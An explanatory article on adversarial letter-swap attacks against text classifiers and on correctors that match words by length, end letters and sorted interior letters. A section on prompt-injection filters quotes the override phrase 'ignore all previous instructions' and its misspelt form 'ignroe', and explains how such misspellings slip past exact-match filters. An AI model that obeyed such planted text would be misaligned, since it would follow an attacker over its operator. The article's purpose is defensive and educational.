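# Recovering words from letter swaps in adversarial text attacks

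## Letter-swap attacks and the task of undoing them

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter chooses between "spam" and "not spam", and a sentiment classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to label text from thousands of labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary text but still make mistakes when someone deliberately changes a letter or two.

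*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) illustrates a letter-swap attack with a one-line review: "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The classifier labeled the review positive, but switched to negative when "beautiful" was changed to "beuatiful", although hardly any reader would interpret the review differently. The misspelled review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err, while a person would still give the original answer.

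A letter swap exchanges two adjacent letters in a word, as in "beuatiful" for "beautiful". Unless stated otherwise, both are interior letters, meaning neither the first nor the last. A jumble is any reordering of a word's interior letters, and a single swap is the smallest case. Spammers have long used such misspellings to get past filters while keeping their messages readable, and people have also used them to get around automated censorship.

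*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal definition. A model is k-robust at a sentence S, for some small number k, if its output stays the same whenever S is changed by k or fewer single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. Any sentence within that range that changes the output is an adversarial example. An attack is then a search for such a sentence, but the definition doesn't consider how people read the result. Replacing one letter turns "not worth seeing" into "now worth seeing", and a classifier would be right to change its answer. An attack is only interesting if people still read the text as before, so much of the case for letter swaps depends on research into human reading.

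### Four edits and their effect on a classifier

Pruthi and colleagues let their attacker make four kinds of edit, all inside a word. These correspond to the four basic typing errors that *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists: transposition, deletion, replacement and insertion. Typists often transpose letters when their two hands are out of sync. An attacker's misspelling can therefore look like an ordinary typo.

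The table lists each edit with the accuracy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Pruthi and colleagues trained it further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model had no defense in these tests.

| Edit | What the attacker does | "beautiful" becomes | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two adjacent interior letters | beuatiful | 64.1% | 47.4% |
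| Drop | removes an interior letter | beutiful | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Keyboard | replaces an interior letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | beautuful | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Add | inserts a letter inside the word | beautriful | 46.2% | 26.4% |

Without an attack, BERT classified 90.3% of the reviews correctly. One swap per review lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points, and two swaps lowered it to below chance.

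These figures measure the effect of worst-case edits, not random typos. For a one-edit attack, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit on a review until one flipped the model's answer. For two edits, they kept the single edit that most reduced the model's confidence, then tried every permitted edit on the remaining words. A review counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly throughout the search. The score estimates robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a system gets right under every edit the attacker may make. Because the two-edit search did not try every pair of edits, a more thorough attacker could have lowered the score further. But the search requires many queries to the model, and a real spammer may not be able to make that many.

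Swaps did the least damage of the four, partly because they give the attacker fewer chances to find a change that works. "Beautiful" allows six interior swaps and seven drops, but about two hundred insertions of a lowercase letter.

A letter swap matters because a computer model has no built-in way to recognize that "beuatiful" looks like "beautiful". A word-level model works from a fixed vocabulary, in which each word has a number that points to a list of values the model has learned for that word. "Beuatiful" is not in the vocabulary, so the model replaces it with the "unknown" symbol it uses for all out-of-vocabulary words, and the review in effect loses its most telling word.

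BERT and most language models since work from subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, usually keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones, so a misspelling changes the cuts. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that "doctor" is a single token for several current tokenizers, while "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro" with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and "doc" and "tro" with that of a multilingual version of BERT. A piece can also mislead the model if it is a common word with an unrelated meaning. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "youneg", a misspelling of "young", splits into "you" and "neg".

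Pruthi and colleagues found that letter swaps hurt BERT, a subword model, more than a word-level classifier, even though some fragment of a misspelled word survives in a subword model's input. One swap cut the word-level classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 64.3%, a loss of 15 points. BERT lost 26 points but had started much higher, so both ended at about 64%. A word-level model treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, which gives the attacker few distinct inputs to try. A subword model can split each misspelling into a different sequence of pieces, so the attacker can try misspellings until one has the wanted effect.

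Pruthi and colleagues checked whether altered reviews still meant the same thing to people, using 50 attacked reviews that had led to a wrong label and 50 unchanged ones. The sentiment was preserved in 48 of the attacked reviews and 49 of the unchanged ones. The check was small and covered only sentiment, but a difference of one review suggests that the edits did little to change what the reviews meant.

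### Why attackers spare the first and last letters

The rule that an attacker edits only interior letters comes from psychology. In an unpublished doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) reported about 16 experiments with adults and children. Some kept the first two and last two letters of each word in place and randomised the order of the rest. Others replaced some letters with x's. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely independently of their position, and that larger units of spelling seem to matter only at the beginnings and endings of words. In a letter to *New Scientist*, Rawlinson (1999) recalled that randomising the middle letters had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader had noticed only four or five errors on a full page.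 The demonstration in the letter kept two letters fixed at each end, a milder change than under the rule attackers later adopted, which fixes only one.

The idea became famous in September 2003 through an anonymous text that spread by email. Its writer claimed, in jumbled spelling, that a researcher at Cambridge University had found that letter order does not matter as long as "the frist and lsat ltteer" are in the right place. Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, found no such research there and called the claim about letter order "clearly wrong". His best evidence was a headline jumbled by the same rule, "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", in which most people will need a moment to recognize "manslaughter".

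The original text is so easy to read partly because, as Davis points out, short words barely change, and words like "the" and "and", which carry the grammar, stay intact. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words have their normal spelling. Many of the other words swap only neighbouring letters ("porbelm" is easier than "pborlem"), the jumbles tend to preserve the sound of the word, and none of them spells a different word, as "slat" does for "salt". In a later version of the page, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, Davis and Dennis Norris rewrote the opening as "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which follows the same rule but is much harder to read.

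Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much letter swaps hinder reading. Thirty students at Durham University read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. Sentences with swaps had them in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words. Readers make more and longer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) when text is harder.

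| Position of the swap | "problem" printed as | Words per minute | Slowdown | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Interior | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

Letter order therefore matters, and reading slows wherever in a word the swap falls. The readers answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they did not understand a few words. Rayner and colleagues think their figures understate the slowdown because they left the other words unchanged. An attacker can use the finding that interior swaps disturb people least.

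A newer experiment found the same ranking. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 young and 20 older adults. Both groups slowed down most for swaps at the beginnings of words, then at the ends, then inside. Yet comprehension averaged 94% and did not depend on where the swaps were. Asked afterwards to circle any word they could not understand, 31 of the 40 readers circled none of the swapped words, not even those like "rpoblem". This somewhat weakens the case for the rule, because swaps at the edges of words slowed readers but did not stop them from understanding. An attacker who only needs to be understood therefore has no strong reason to avoid such swaps.

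The evidence that people can read altered words also varies across the four edits. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which a string of letters appears too briefly to notice, just before a word the participant must recognise. "Gadren" speeds up recognition of "garden" about as much as "garden" itself does. "Blck" still helps with "black", and "juastice" with "justice", which is some evidence that people can cope with dropped and added letters. Replaced letters are harder to read. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced interior ones ("pncblem") and tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem"). The comparison with keyboard edits is loose, because those words had two wrong letters each and a keyboard edit changes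 only one. Still, the claim that people can read straight through the edits is best supported for swaps.

### The usual attack constraints

Out of this research came a set of assumptions about what an attacker will do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues wrote them down as a list, naming them after the first authors of two papers on defences that relied on them. Under the usual attack constraints, the attacker:

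- leaves the first letter of every word alone;
- leaves the last letter of every word alone;
- leaves words of fewer than four characters alone;
- edits each word at most once;
- uses only lowercase English letters.

A "word" here is any string of characters between two spaces, so the spaces stay in place too. Pruthi and colleagues also exempted very common words, such as "the" and "with", whatever their length.

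The constraints leave the attacker few options. A word of n letters has n − 2 interior letters and so at most n − 3 interior swaps. In the review of the "triumph", five words are long enough to attack, with 27 different swaps between them. Making two swaps in two different words gives 289 versions of the sentence. This set of changes was enough to defeat BERT, but it is small and orderly. Anyone who wants to reverse the swaps already knows each word's length, its first and last letters, and all the letters in between.

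Real attackers may not respect these limits, which aim to keep every word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that in classification only the overall meaning of the sentence has to be preserved, so an attacker may be willing to make a word or two unreadable.

### Correcting the text before classifying it

The most direct defence is to repair the spelling first. Pruthi and colleagues place a corrector, W, in front of the classifier, C. The corrector takes the possibly altered text x and replaces suspect words with dictionary words, and the classifier receives only the result. The whole system computes

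C(W(x)).

If the attacked review x contains "beuatiful" and the corrector W changes it to "beautiful", the classifier C receives the original review and assigns the same label as it would have without the attack. In the 2019 tests, the best corrector restored BERT's accuracy to 89.1% under a single swap.

Keeping the corrector separate from the classifier lets one corrector serve many classifiers. The corrector, W, can also learn from any large body of text without anyone labeling it, because training examples are easy to make by misspelling words at random in clean sentences. W is trained to recover the originals.

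A defence against letter swaps can restore the original text, lead the classifier to the right label, or both. If x is the original text, x′ the attacked version and y the right label, the corrector W restores the text when W(x′) = x, and the system gives the right answer when C(W(x′)) = y, where C is the classifier. Either can happen without the other. Perfect restoration only returns the classifier to its ordinary performance, and BERT mislabelled almost one in ten unattacked reviews. A corrector that turned "beuatiful" into "bountiful" would get the word wrong, but the classifier might well label the review positive anyway. That would be good enough for sentiment classification, but not for translation or for a person who wants to read the repaired text.

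The two goals also need different measures. Word error rate, the share of words that a corrector outputs wrongly, measures the first. Robust accuracy measures the second. Pruthi and colleagues found that the corrector with the fewest word errors was not always the one that protected the classifier best. Word error rate counts every mistake equally, but an attacker who can query the combined system will look for a mistake that changes the label.

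The corrector also has to handle unattacked text, since it runs on all input. Ideally it leaves clean text unchanged, so that W(x) = x, but it may change words that are unusual but correct. In a paraphrase-detection test, one of Pruthi and colleagues' correctors altered some correctly spelled names, and BERT's accuracy on unattacked sentence pairs dropped from 89% to 84%.

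## Matching by length, end letters and letter inventory

A corrector can undo a letter swap by finding a dictionary word with the same length, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between, in any order. It doesn't have to identify which letters moved.

A convenient way to do this is to reduce each word to a signature: its first letter, its interior letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter. For a word w with the letters c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, where n is at least 2, the signature is

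σ(w) = (c₁, sort(c₂ … cₙ₋₁), cₙ).

The interior letters of "beautiful" are e, a, u, t, i, f and u, or aefituu in alphabetical order. The word's signature is (b, aefituu, l), and "beuatiful" has the same one.

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) calls this operation BE-sorting, because the beginning and end of the word stay in place. ("Typoglycemia" is a popular name for the ability to read jumbled words.) In its example, "embedding" becomes "ebddeimng", as does any jumble of its inner letters, such as "ebdimnedg". *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, lists the operation among methods that ignore the order of characters. These methods usually give the model the sorted string in place of the word, without turning it back into English. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) likewise gives a classifier codes that words share with their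 typos. A corrector also needs a way to get from the sorted string back to the word.

### Building the table and looking up a word

The method is a variant of an old programming exercise, finding all the anagrams in a dictionary. GNU's *Finding Anagrams from a Dictionary*, a page with a worked program, credits the solution to Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*: sort the letters of each word, and all words that are anagrams of one another get the same result. The anagram programs sort every letter, while a corrector for interior swaps leaves the first and last where they are. Otherwise the steps are the same:

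1. Compute the signature of every word in the dictionary.
2. Store each word in a table under its signature, next to any other words that have the same one.
3. When a suspect word arrives, compute its signature.
4. Return the words stored under that signature.

Programming Praxis' *Anagrams* (2009) uses a hash table for this. A hash table calculates a storage position from the key, so the program can go straight to the right entry. The first two steps happen once, when someone sets up the corrector, and the last two happen for each suspect word.

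Suppose the corrector receives "beuatiful". It keeps the b and the l, sorts "euatifu" into "aefituu", and looks up (b, aefituu, l). The only word stored there is "beautiful", so the corrector uses it. Some lookups return more than one word. "Form" and "from" collide because both have the signature (f, or, m), and the table alone isn't enough to determine which one the writer meant.

The corrector also needs a rule for deciding which words are suspect. The simplest is to remove punctuation, convert capitals to lowercase, and look up only words that are absent from the dictionary. The corrector can skip words of three letters or fewer, because they have at most one interior letter and nothing to reorder. This saves a lot of work, since they make up 41% of running text in Norvig's *English Letter Frequency Counts*, a tally of about 744 billion words in books that Google scanned.

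Building the table takes little computation. Sorting m letters takes on the order of m log m steps, and fewer if the program just counts how often each of the 26 letters occurs. Norvig's list has 97,565 distinct words with an average length of 7.6 letters, so a program would process about 740,000 letters. In a programming notebook by Downey, building an anagram table from a full word list took 180 milliseconds. The table also takes little memory, since it holds each word once along with its signature.

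A lookup requires sorting the letters of one word and reading one entry, and on average the time doesn't grow with the size of the dictionary. Comparing the suspect word with every word in the dictionary would be slower, taking 97,565 comparisons with Norvig's list. Generating every possible rearrangement of the suspect word's interior and checking whether each is a word would also be slower, taking up to 2,520 lookups for "beuatiful". Trying to undo each of that word's six possible swaps would be fast too, but it would fail if the attacker had made more than one swap in the word.

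### Why the signature matches all jumbles and nothing else

The method depends on two facts, both easy to prove.

First, a jumble never changes any of the signature's three parts. By definition, it leaves the first and last letters in place and only reorders the ones between them. The alphabetical list of the interior letters stays the same because reordering doesn't change how many times each letter occurs.

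Second, if two words have the same signature, each is a jumble of the other. They have the same first letter and the same last letter. Their sorted interiors are identical, so every letter occurs equally often inside both words. It is then possible to pair each interior letter of one word with an identical letter in the other, and moving the letters to their partners' positions turns the first word into the second. (This counts a word as a trivial jumble of itself.)

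The corresponding rule for anagrams, given on the programming blog The Universe of Discourse, is that two words have the same sorted form if and only if they are anagrams. The blog's example is "megalodon" and "moonglade", which both become "adeglmnoo". One ends in n and the other in e, so their signatures differ and they are not jumbles of each other.

The number of strings that share a signature follows from counting arrangements. "Beautiful" has seven interior letters. Seven different letters would have 7! = 5,040 arrangements, but exchanging the two u's makes no difference, so the number is

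7!/2! = 5,040/2 = 2,520.

Of these 2,520 arrangements, one is the correct spelling and the rest are jumbles. Only six can be made from the original by swapping one pair of adjacent letters: "baeutiful", "beuatiful", "beatuiful", "beauitful", "beautfiul" and "beautiufl". The same table entry covers these six and more thorough scrambles like "bufituael", which few people would recognise at a glance.

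The number of swaps therefore doesn't matter. Any series of interior swaps is still a jumble, so a corrector based on signatures doesn't need the usual limit of one edit per word and can undo ten swaps in "beautiful" as easily as one. Conversely, a series of adjacent swaps can produce any jumble, for instance by moving the letters into place one at a time. The signature thus removes exactly the information that interior swaps can alter.

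A corrector that looks at one word in isolation and tolerates every jumble of its inner letters cannot keep more information than the word's length, end letters and letter inventory. For example, it cannot distinguish "form" from "from", because swapping the inner letters turns one into the other.

When the attacker is limited to one swap, this tolerance lets in words that could not have been the original. "Except" and "expect" share the signature (e, cepx, t), so the table returns both for the suspect word "excpet". Only "except" is one swap away from "excpet", but the signature does not keep the order of the middle letters, which would have ruled out "expect".

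### What each part of the signature contributes

Length alone is a weak filter. A corrector that uses only the length of "beuatiful" can rule out about 89% of the 97,565 words on Norvig's list, but that leaves 11,079 nine-letter candidates. A seven-letter word, the most common length, leaves 14,392. Length is much more useful for very long words, since only 158 words on the list have 17 letters.

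Matching the end letters as well as the length narrows the candidates a great deal. There are 26 × 26 = 676 possible pairs of first and last letters. An even spread of the nine-letter words would leave about 16 for each pair, but the real number varies widely because English words end in s or e far more often than in j or q. Nine-letter words that begin with b and end with l include "bountiful", "botanical", "bilateral" and "bronchial" as well as "beautiful".

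The interior letters distinguish these words. Even "bountiful", which looks very similar to "beautiful", has an n and an o instead of an a and an e.

| What has to match | Value for "beuatiful" | Dictionary words that match |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 | 11,079 words on Norvig's list |
| Length and end letters | 9, b, l | "beautiful", "bountiful", "botanical", "bilateral" and others |
| Signature | (b, aefituu, l) | "beautiful" |
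| All letters, sorted | abefiltuu | "beautiful" |

The signature makes the length check redundant, because a signature has as many letters as its word. Many programs check the length first anyway, because comparing two numbers takes a single step and, if they differ, the program doesn't need to sort the letters. This saves time when a program compares words pair by pair, but almost none when it uses a hash table.

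The key in the last row sorts the whole word, including the end letters, as the anagram programs do. It also recovers words whose first or last letter has moved, such as "ebautiful" or "beautiflu", which the signature misses. It treats 9!/2! = 181,440 arrangements of "beautiful" as the same word, compared with 2,520 for the signature.

This extra tolerance means the all-letters key distinguishes fewer real words. The GNU program groups "babbler", "blabber" and "brabble" together, while the signature would separate "brabble" because it ends in e. The all-letters key also merges "listen" and "silent", which differ in their first and last letters. The problem is worst for short words, since the all-letters key merges two- and three-letter words such as "on" with "no" and "how" with "who". The signature keeps all of these separate. Among roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National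 Corpus, Sperduti and Moreo counted 1,372 that collide under the signature and 13,904 that collide under the all-letters key.

If attackers follow the usual constraints, the signature is the better choice because the looser key discards information that the attacks leave intact. If they also move end letters, a corrector could try the signature first and use the looser key only if the signature finds no match.

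### Watch-lists in prompt filters

Some filters that protect large language models from prompt injection use the same comparison. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions such as "ignore all previous instructions" into text that a model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of its operator's. A filter searching for that exact phrase will miss "ignroe all previous instructions", though the model may still interpret it correctly.

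The *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes example code for a filter that handles such spellings. After searching for suspicious phrases, the code compares each word of the input with a watch-list of six words: "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "delete" and "system". Two words match if they have the same length, the same first letter, the same last letter and the same interior letters when sorted. "Ignroe" matches "ignore" because both have six letters, start with i, end with e and have the interior letters g, n, o and r. The filter doesn't need a table because it has only six words to compare.

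The function also matches correctly spelled words, since every word has the same signature as itself. In OWASP's example, a single match causes the whole request to be rejected, so someone who asked "Which operating system do you support?" would be told "I cannot process that request." The example shows the technique clearly, but a public service that used the code unchanged would reject many harmless questions.

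One remedy is to correct the spelling of watched words before searching for forbidden phrases. Open Identity Platform's *Prompt Injection Mitigation in AI Systems Using API Gateway* (2026) does this in OpenIG, an open-source gateway that passes requests from users to a model. Its watch-list has seven words, including "ignore", "previous" and "instructions". The code replaces a word in the request with a watch-list word if the two have the same length, the same first and last letters, and the same interior letters in any order. In the article's example, a request begins "ignroe all previous instructions". The code changes the first word to "ignore", finds the forbidden phrase and blocks the request. The filter would allow a question that merely mentions an operating system, because the question contains no forbidden phrase.

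The article calls the code a proof of concept, and one blocked request doesn't show how often the filter would work in practice. The repair also slightly alters clean text. The code strips punctuation and capitals before comparing words, then inserts the match as it appears on the watch list, so the model receives "system" instead of "System." at the end of a sentence.

A separate OpenIG filter, described in Open Identity Platform's *Class TypoglycemiaDetector*, reports matches without replacing anything. It compares signatures in the same way, then discards any match where the Damerau–Levenshtein distance between the two words is above a limit that the operator sets. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions, substitutions and adjacent swaps that turns one string into another. The limit is meant to avoid false alarms from real words that happen to share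 a signature with a watched word.

The documentation wrongly gives "satin" and "saint" as an example of words that collide. One ends in n and the other in t, so they would collide only under the all-letters key. "Except" and "expect" do collide, but they are two substitutions apart, so a limit of one edit would keep them from matching each other. That limit can't separate "form" and "from", which are a single swap apart, as close as any misspelling the filter is supposed to catch.

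A watch-list suits these filters because the operator knows in advance which words matter. The list can be short, and collisions are rarely a problem. For example, no other common English word has the same signature as "ignore" or "system". But a watch-list can only detect its own words or, as in OpenIG's gateway, restore them, so it would miss "beuatiful". Protecting a sentiment classifier requires a full dictionary because thousands of words, such as "beautiful" and "tedious", could determine a film review's label. A full dictionary can restore any word it contains, but it also contains both members of every colliding pair, so its users have to deal with ambiguities that a six-word list avoids.

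### Added, dropped and substituted letters

Reordering a word's interior letters leaves its signature unchanged, but any other change to them alters it. Adding or dropping an interior letter changes the length, and substituting one letter for another changes the letter inventory. The misspellings of "beautiful" used earlier to illustrate these edits all have signatures with no entry in the table.

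| Edit | Misspelling | Signature | Words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | beuatiful | (b, aefituu, l) | beautiful |
| Drop | beutiful | (b, efituu, l) | none |
| Add | beautriful | (b, aefirtuu, l) | none |
| Keyboard | beautuful | (b, aeftuuu, l) | none |

A corrector that uses signatures alone therefore protects against only the least damaging of the four edits that Pruthi and colleagues tested.

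Finding nothing is at least a recognisable failure. The corrector can leave the word as it is or hand it to another method. With shorter words, the altered signature sometimes belongs to a different word:

- Dropping the r from "trial" gives "tial", which has the same signature as "tail".
- Adding an r to "fist" can give "fisrt", which has the same signature as "first".
- Replacing the o in "worst" with its keyboard neighbour i gives "wirst", which has the same signature as "wrist".

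In each case the table returns a single word, as it does for a correct repair, so the corrector cannot detect the error. "Fisrt" would probably fool a human reader too, at least without the rest of the sentence. "Wirst" is a more serious problem for sentiment classification. If a review calls a film "the wirst of the year", most people will guess "worst", but the corrector will change it to "wrist" and remove the most negative word in the sentence.

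## When several dictionary words fit, or none does

Looking up a signature recovers the original word only if the dictionary contains that word and no other word with the same signature. The lookup is ambiguous for words such as "form" and "from", which share a signature, and it cannot recover a name or technical term that the dictionary lacks.

Some collisions are harder to deal with than others, depending on how many ways there are to arrange the interior letters.

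| Colliding words | Signature | Possible interior orders | Orders that spell no word | Swaps between the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| form, from | (f, or, m) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| salt, slat | (s, al, t) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| there, three | (t, ehr, e) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| except, expect | (e, cepx, t) | 24 | 22 | 3 |

Swapping the two interior letters of "form" gives "from", which is also a word, so the result doesn't look like a misspelling. "There" and "three" share their signature with four strings that are not words, such as "tehre". A corrector can detect that "tehre" is misspelled, but it must then choose between "there" and "three".

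A limit of one swap would settle "tehre", as it does "excpet", because "tehre" is one swap from "there" and two from "three". But "colud" is one swap from both "could" and "cloud", so you can't tell from the letters alone which word the writer used.

### How often words collide

Sperduti and Moreo counted 1,372 colliding words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. These words share 681 signatures, so nearly all the collisions are pairs. They make up only about 0.12% of the 1,094,782 distinct strings that result from splitting the text at spaces.

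The percentage is low partly because the vocabulary is so large. It has a million strings, including many names and rare words, and is about eleven times as long as Norvig's word list. The 1,372 colliding words would make up 1.4% of a dictionary the size of Norvig's if it contained them all.

Colliding words also make up a much larger share of running text than of the vocabulary. The 1,372 colliding words occur 1,828 times each on average, for a total of about 2.5 million occurrences. That is 2.5% of the corpus, or one word in 40. The frequencies are very uneven, with a standard deviation of 16,023, almost nine times the average. A few common words, such as "from", "there" and "could", account for much of the total.

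The problem is far worse with the all-letters key, where 13,904 colliding words share 5,703 sorted forms. These words occur 2,567 times each on average, or about 36 million times in total, which is more than a third of the corpus. Many of those occurrences are short words like "how" and "who".

### Choosing between colliding words by context

People rarely confuse "form" and "from" in a sentence, because the two words are used so differently. Sperduti and Moreo tested whether BERT could also use context to tell such words apart. In every corpus sentence that contained a colliding word, they replaced the word with a blank and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. For example, the candidates for "This chestnut was second to Royal ___ at Newbury last month" were "cedar" and "cader." They used standard BERT, which had not been trained on this corpus, and gave it no extra training for the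 task.

BERT chose the right word in 96.58% of 2,551,690 sentences. It made about 87,000 wrong choices, fewer than one for every 1,000 words in the corpus. With all letters sorted, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.01%, but there were 36,231,306 sentences, so it made about 1.1 million wrong choices, twelve times as many.

BERT's accuracy varied greatly between words. It recovered "form" 99.7% of the time and "cloud" 99.9%, although "from" and "could" are much more common, so it was not simply choosing the more frequent word. But it chose "enquire" over "Enrique" only 47.5% of the time and "spectre" over "sceptre" 39.1%, both worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. "Spectre" and "sceptre" are both nouns and fit into many of the same sentences, while "form" and "from" seldom do.

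Some of the errors may come from the scoring method. If BERT splits a candidate into several tokens, the test averages their scores, even though the blank has room for only one token. Other errors are hard to attribute to BERT. One test sentence reads "the ash cloud reach over 15,000 metre in height", and BERT chose "could" instead of "cloud", which makes the sentence more grammatical.

A more serious limitation is that the rest of each sentence was clean. Sperduti and Moreo wanted to know how much the contexts of colliding words differ, and did not test BERT on jumbled text. An attacker who can make several edits may also damage the words that provide the clues. Two swaps turn "I have just signed the form" into "I have just singed the from", and every word is still in the dictionary.

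One way around this is to train a model on signatures, so that it never relies on the order of a word's interior letters. Sperduti and Moreo trained two small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, one on ordinary text and one on text with the interior letters of every word sorted. On eight tests of language understanding, the ordinary model averaged 0.712 and the sorted one 0.675 after the same amount of training, but the sorted model reached 0.709 with four times as much. So a model can learn nearly as well from text in which any neighbouring word might also be ambiguous, though the ordinary model did not get the extra training and might have improved too.

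### Swaps that produce another valid word

A swap can turn "trial" into "trail". Spelling-correction researchers call this a real-word error because the result is itself a word. Kukich (1992), in *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, gives the example "see you in five minuets", where "minuets" is one swap from "minutes". A corrector that tries to correct only unknown words will miss both "trail" and "minuets".

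The alternative is to check every word, including those in the dictionary, but then the corrector may change correct words. *Spellchecking by computer* (Mitton, 1996) describes an early experiment of this kind by Mays and colleagues at IBM. For each word in a sentence, their program generated all the dictionary words that a single typing slip could have turned into it. It then used the frequencies of three-word sequences to calculate which version of the sentence was most probable. Given "The thief licked the lock", it should change "licked" to "picked", but it might instead change "lock" to "rock".

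The experimenters had to give the program an expected error rate. At a high rate, it made many corrections, but many of them were wrong. At a low rate, its corrections were nearly always right, but it missed many errors. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) similarly points out that a program that generates alternatives for every word can find errors anywhere, but also has more chances to flag correct words as errors.

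If the attacker only reorders interior letters, one dictionary word can be turned into another only if the two share a signature, meaning they have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same interior letters in a different order. The corrector therefore only needs to check the one dictionary word in 40 that shares its signature with another, and can leave the rest unchanged.

A corrector that replaced every colliding word in the British National Corpus with BERT's choice would introduce about 87,000 errors into text that nobody had attacked. *A Bayesian hybrid method for context-sensitive spelling correction* suggests proposing a change only if the new word is more probable than the original by a set threshold. A high threshold protects ordinary writers, but an attacker can look for swaps whose corrections fall just short of it.

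No threshold will help when both words fit the context. "The trail lasted three weeks and the jury acquitted him" is clearly about a trial, but "The trail was long and exhausting" could be about a trail or a trial. A human reader would have no reason to suspect a swap in the second sentence. The attacker has changed what the text means to people, so it no longer counts as an adversarial example in the usual sense.

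### Words that the dictionary lacks

A corrector cannot restore a word that is not in its dictionary. If the dictionary predates "deepfake", a lookup for "deepafke" will find nothing. Many surnames, drug names and product names are also missing from dictionaries. Numbers are too, so the corrector cannot undo a swap of two digits.

Words missing from the dictionary are common in ordinary text. Kukich cites Sampson, who compared a dictionary of more than 68,000 word forms with a 50,000-word sample of written English. The dictionary lacked 3.24% of the words in the sample. Just over half of the distinct missing words were proper names or adjectives formed from them, and others were foreign words, abbreviations and negative forms such as "uncongenial".

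Counting each distinct word once makes the gap look much larger. In another study that Kukich cites, Walker and Amsler compared a Merriam-Webster dictionary with eight million words of *New York Times* news wire text. Almost two-thirds of the distinct words in the news text were missing from the dictionary. In a sample of the missing words, a quarter were inflected forms, another quarter were proper nouns, and only a twelfth were misspellings. Most unknown words in a newspaper are therefore correct, so a corrector that treats them all as attacks will mostly be wrong.

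With signature lookup, a correct but unknown word usually matches nothing, and the corrector can leave it unchanged. Sometimes, though, it has the same signature as a dictionary word:

- If the dictionary lacks "Brian", the corrector changes the name to "brain".
- If it lacks "Crusoe", "Robinson Crusoe" becomes "Robinson course".
- The programmers' abbreviation "parms", for "parameters", becomes "prams".
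- In a German sentence, "viel" ("much") becomes "veil".

These changes would happen every time the word appeared, even without an attacker, and changing a name or a piece of code can do more harm than leaving a misspelling. Capital letters might protect some names, but under the usual attack constraints all the text is lowercase. The corrector could also detect the language first or skip code, though text that mixes languages would still be difficult.

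### How large the dictionary should be

Adding words to the dictionary leaves fewer words missing but creates more collisions. A dictionary of N words contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, any of which might collide. Doubling N roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from about 1.25 billion with 50,000 words to 5 billion with 100,000. If the added words were as likely to collide as the old ones, collisions would also roughly quadruple. The real increase is probably smaller, because rare words tend to be long and have more letters in which to differ.

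Adding names to the dictionary can prevent some errors and cause others. Adding "Brian" stops the corrector from changing the name to "brain", but the same letters now spell two dictionary words. If an attacker swaps two letters in "brain" to get "brian", a corrector that checks only unknown words will leave it unchanged.

Research on ordinary typing errors reached conflicting conclusions about the best dictionary size. Kukich reports Peterson's 1986 estimates of the share of single-letter errors that would go unnoticed because they produced another dictionary word. The share rose from 2% with a small dictionary to 10% with 50,000 words and almost 16% with 350,000. These figures cover insertions, deletions and substitutions as well as swaps. Peterson recommended keeping dictionaries fairly small.

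A larger dictionary usually helps, because a rare word in ordinary text is much more likely to be correct than to be a slip for another word. Damerau and Mays reported in 1989 on tests of word lists against more than 22 million words of real text. When they extended a list from 50,000 to 60,000 words, it stopped flagging 1,348 correct words as errors and missed only 23 more real errors.

That argument is weaker for adversarial text. Typists make errors without regard to the dictionary, but an attacker can search for the few swaps that produce an obscure valid word. Someone who knows that the list contains "prat" can use it in place of "part". The 23 missed errors therefore matter more for adversarial text than for ordinary typing.

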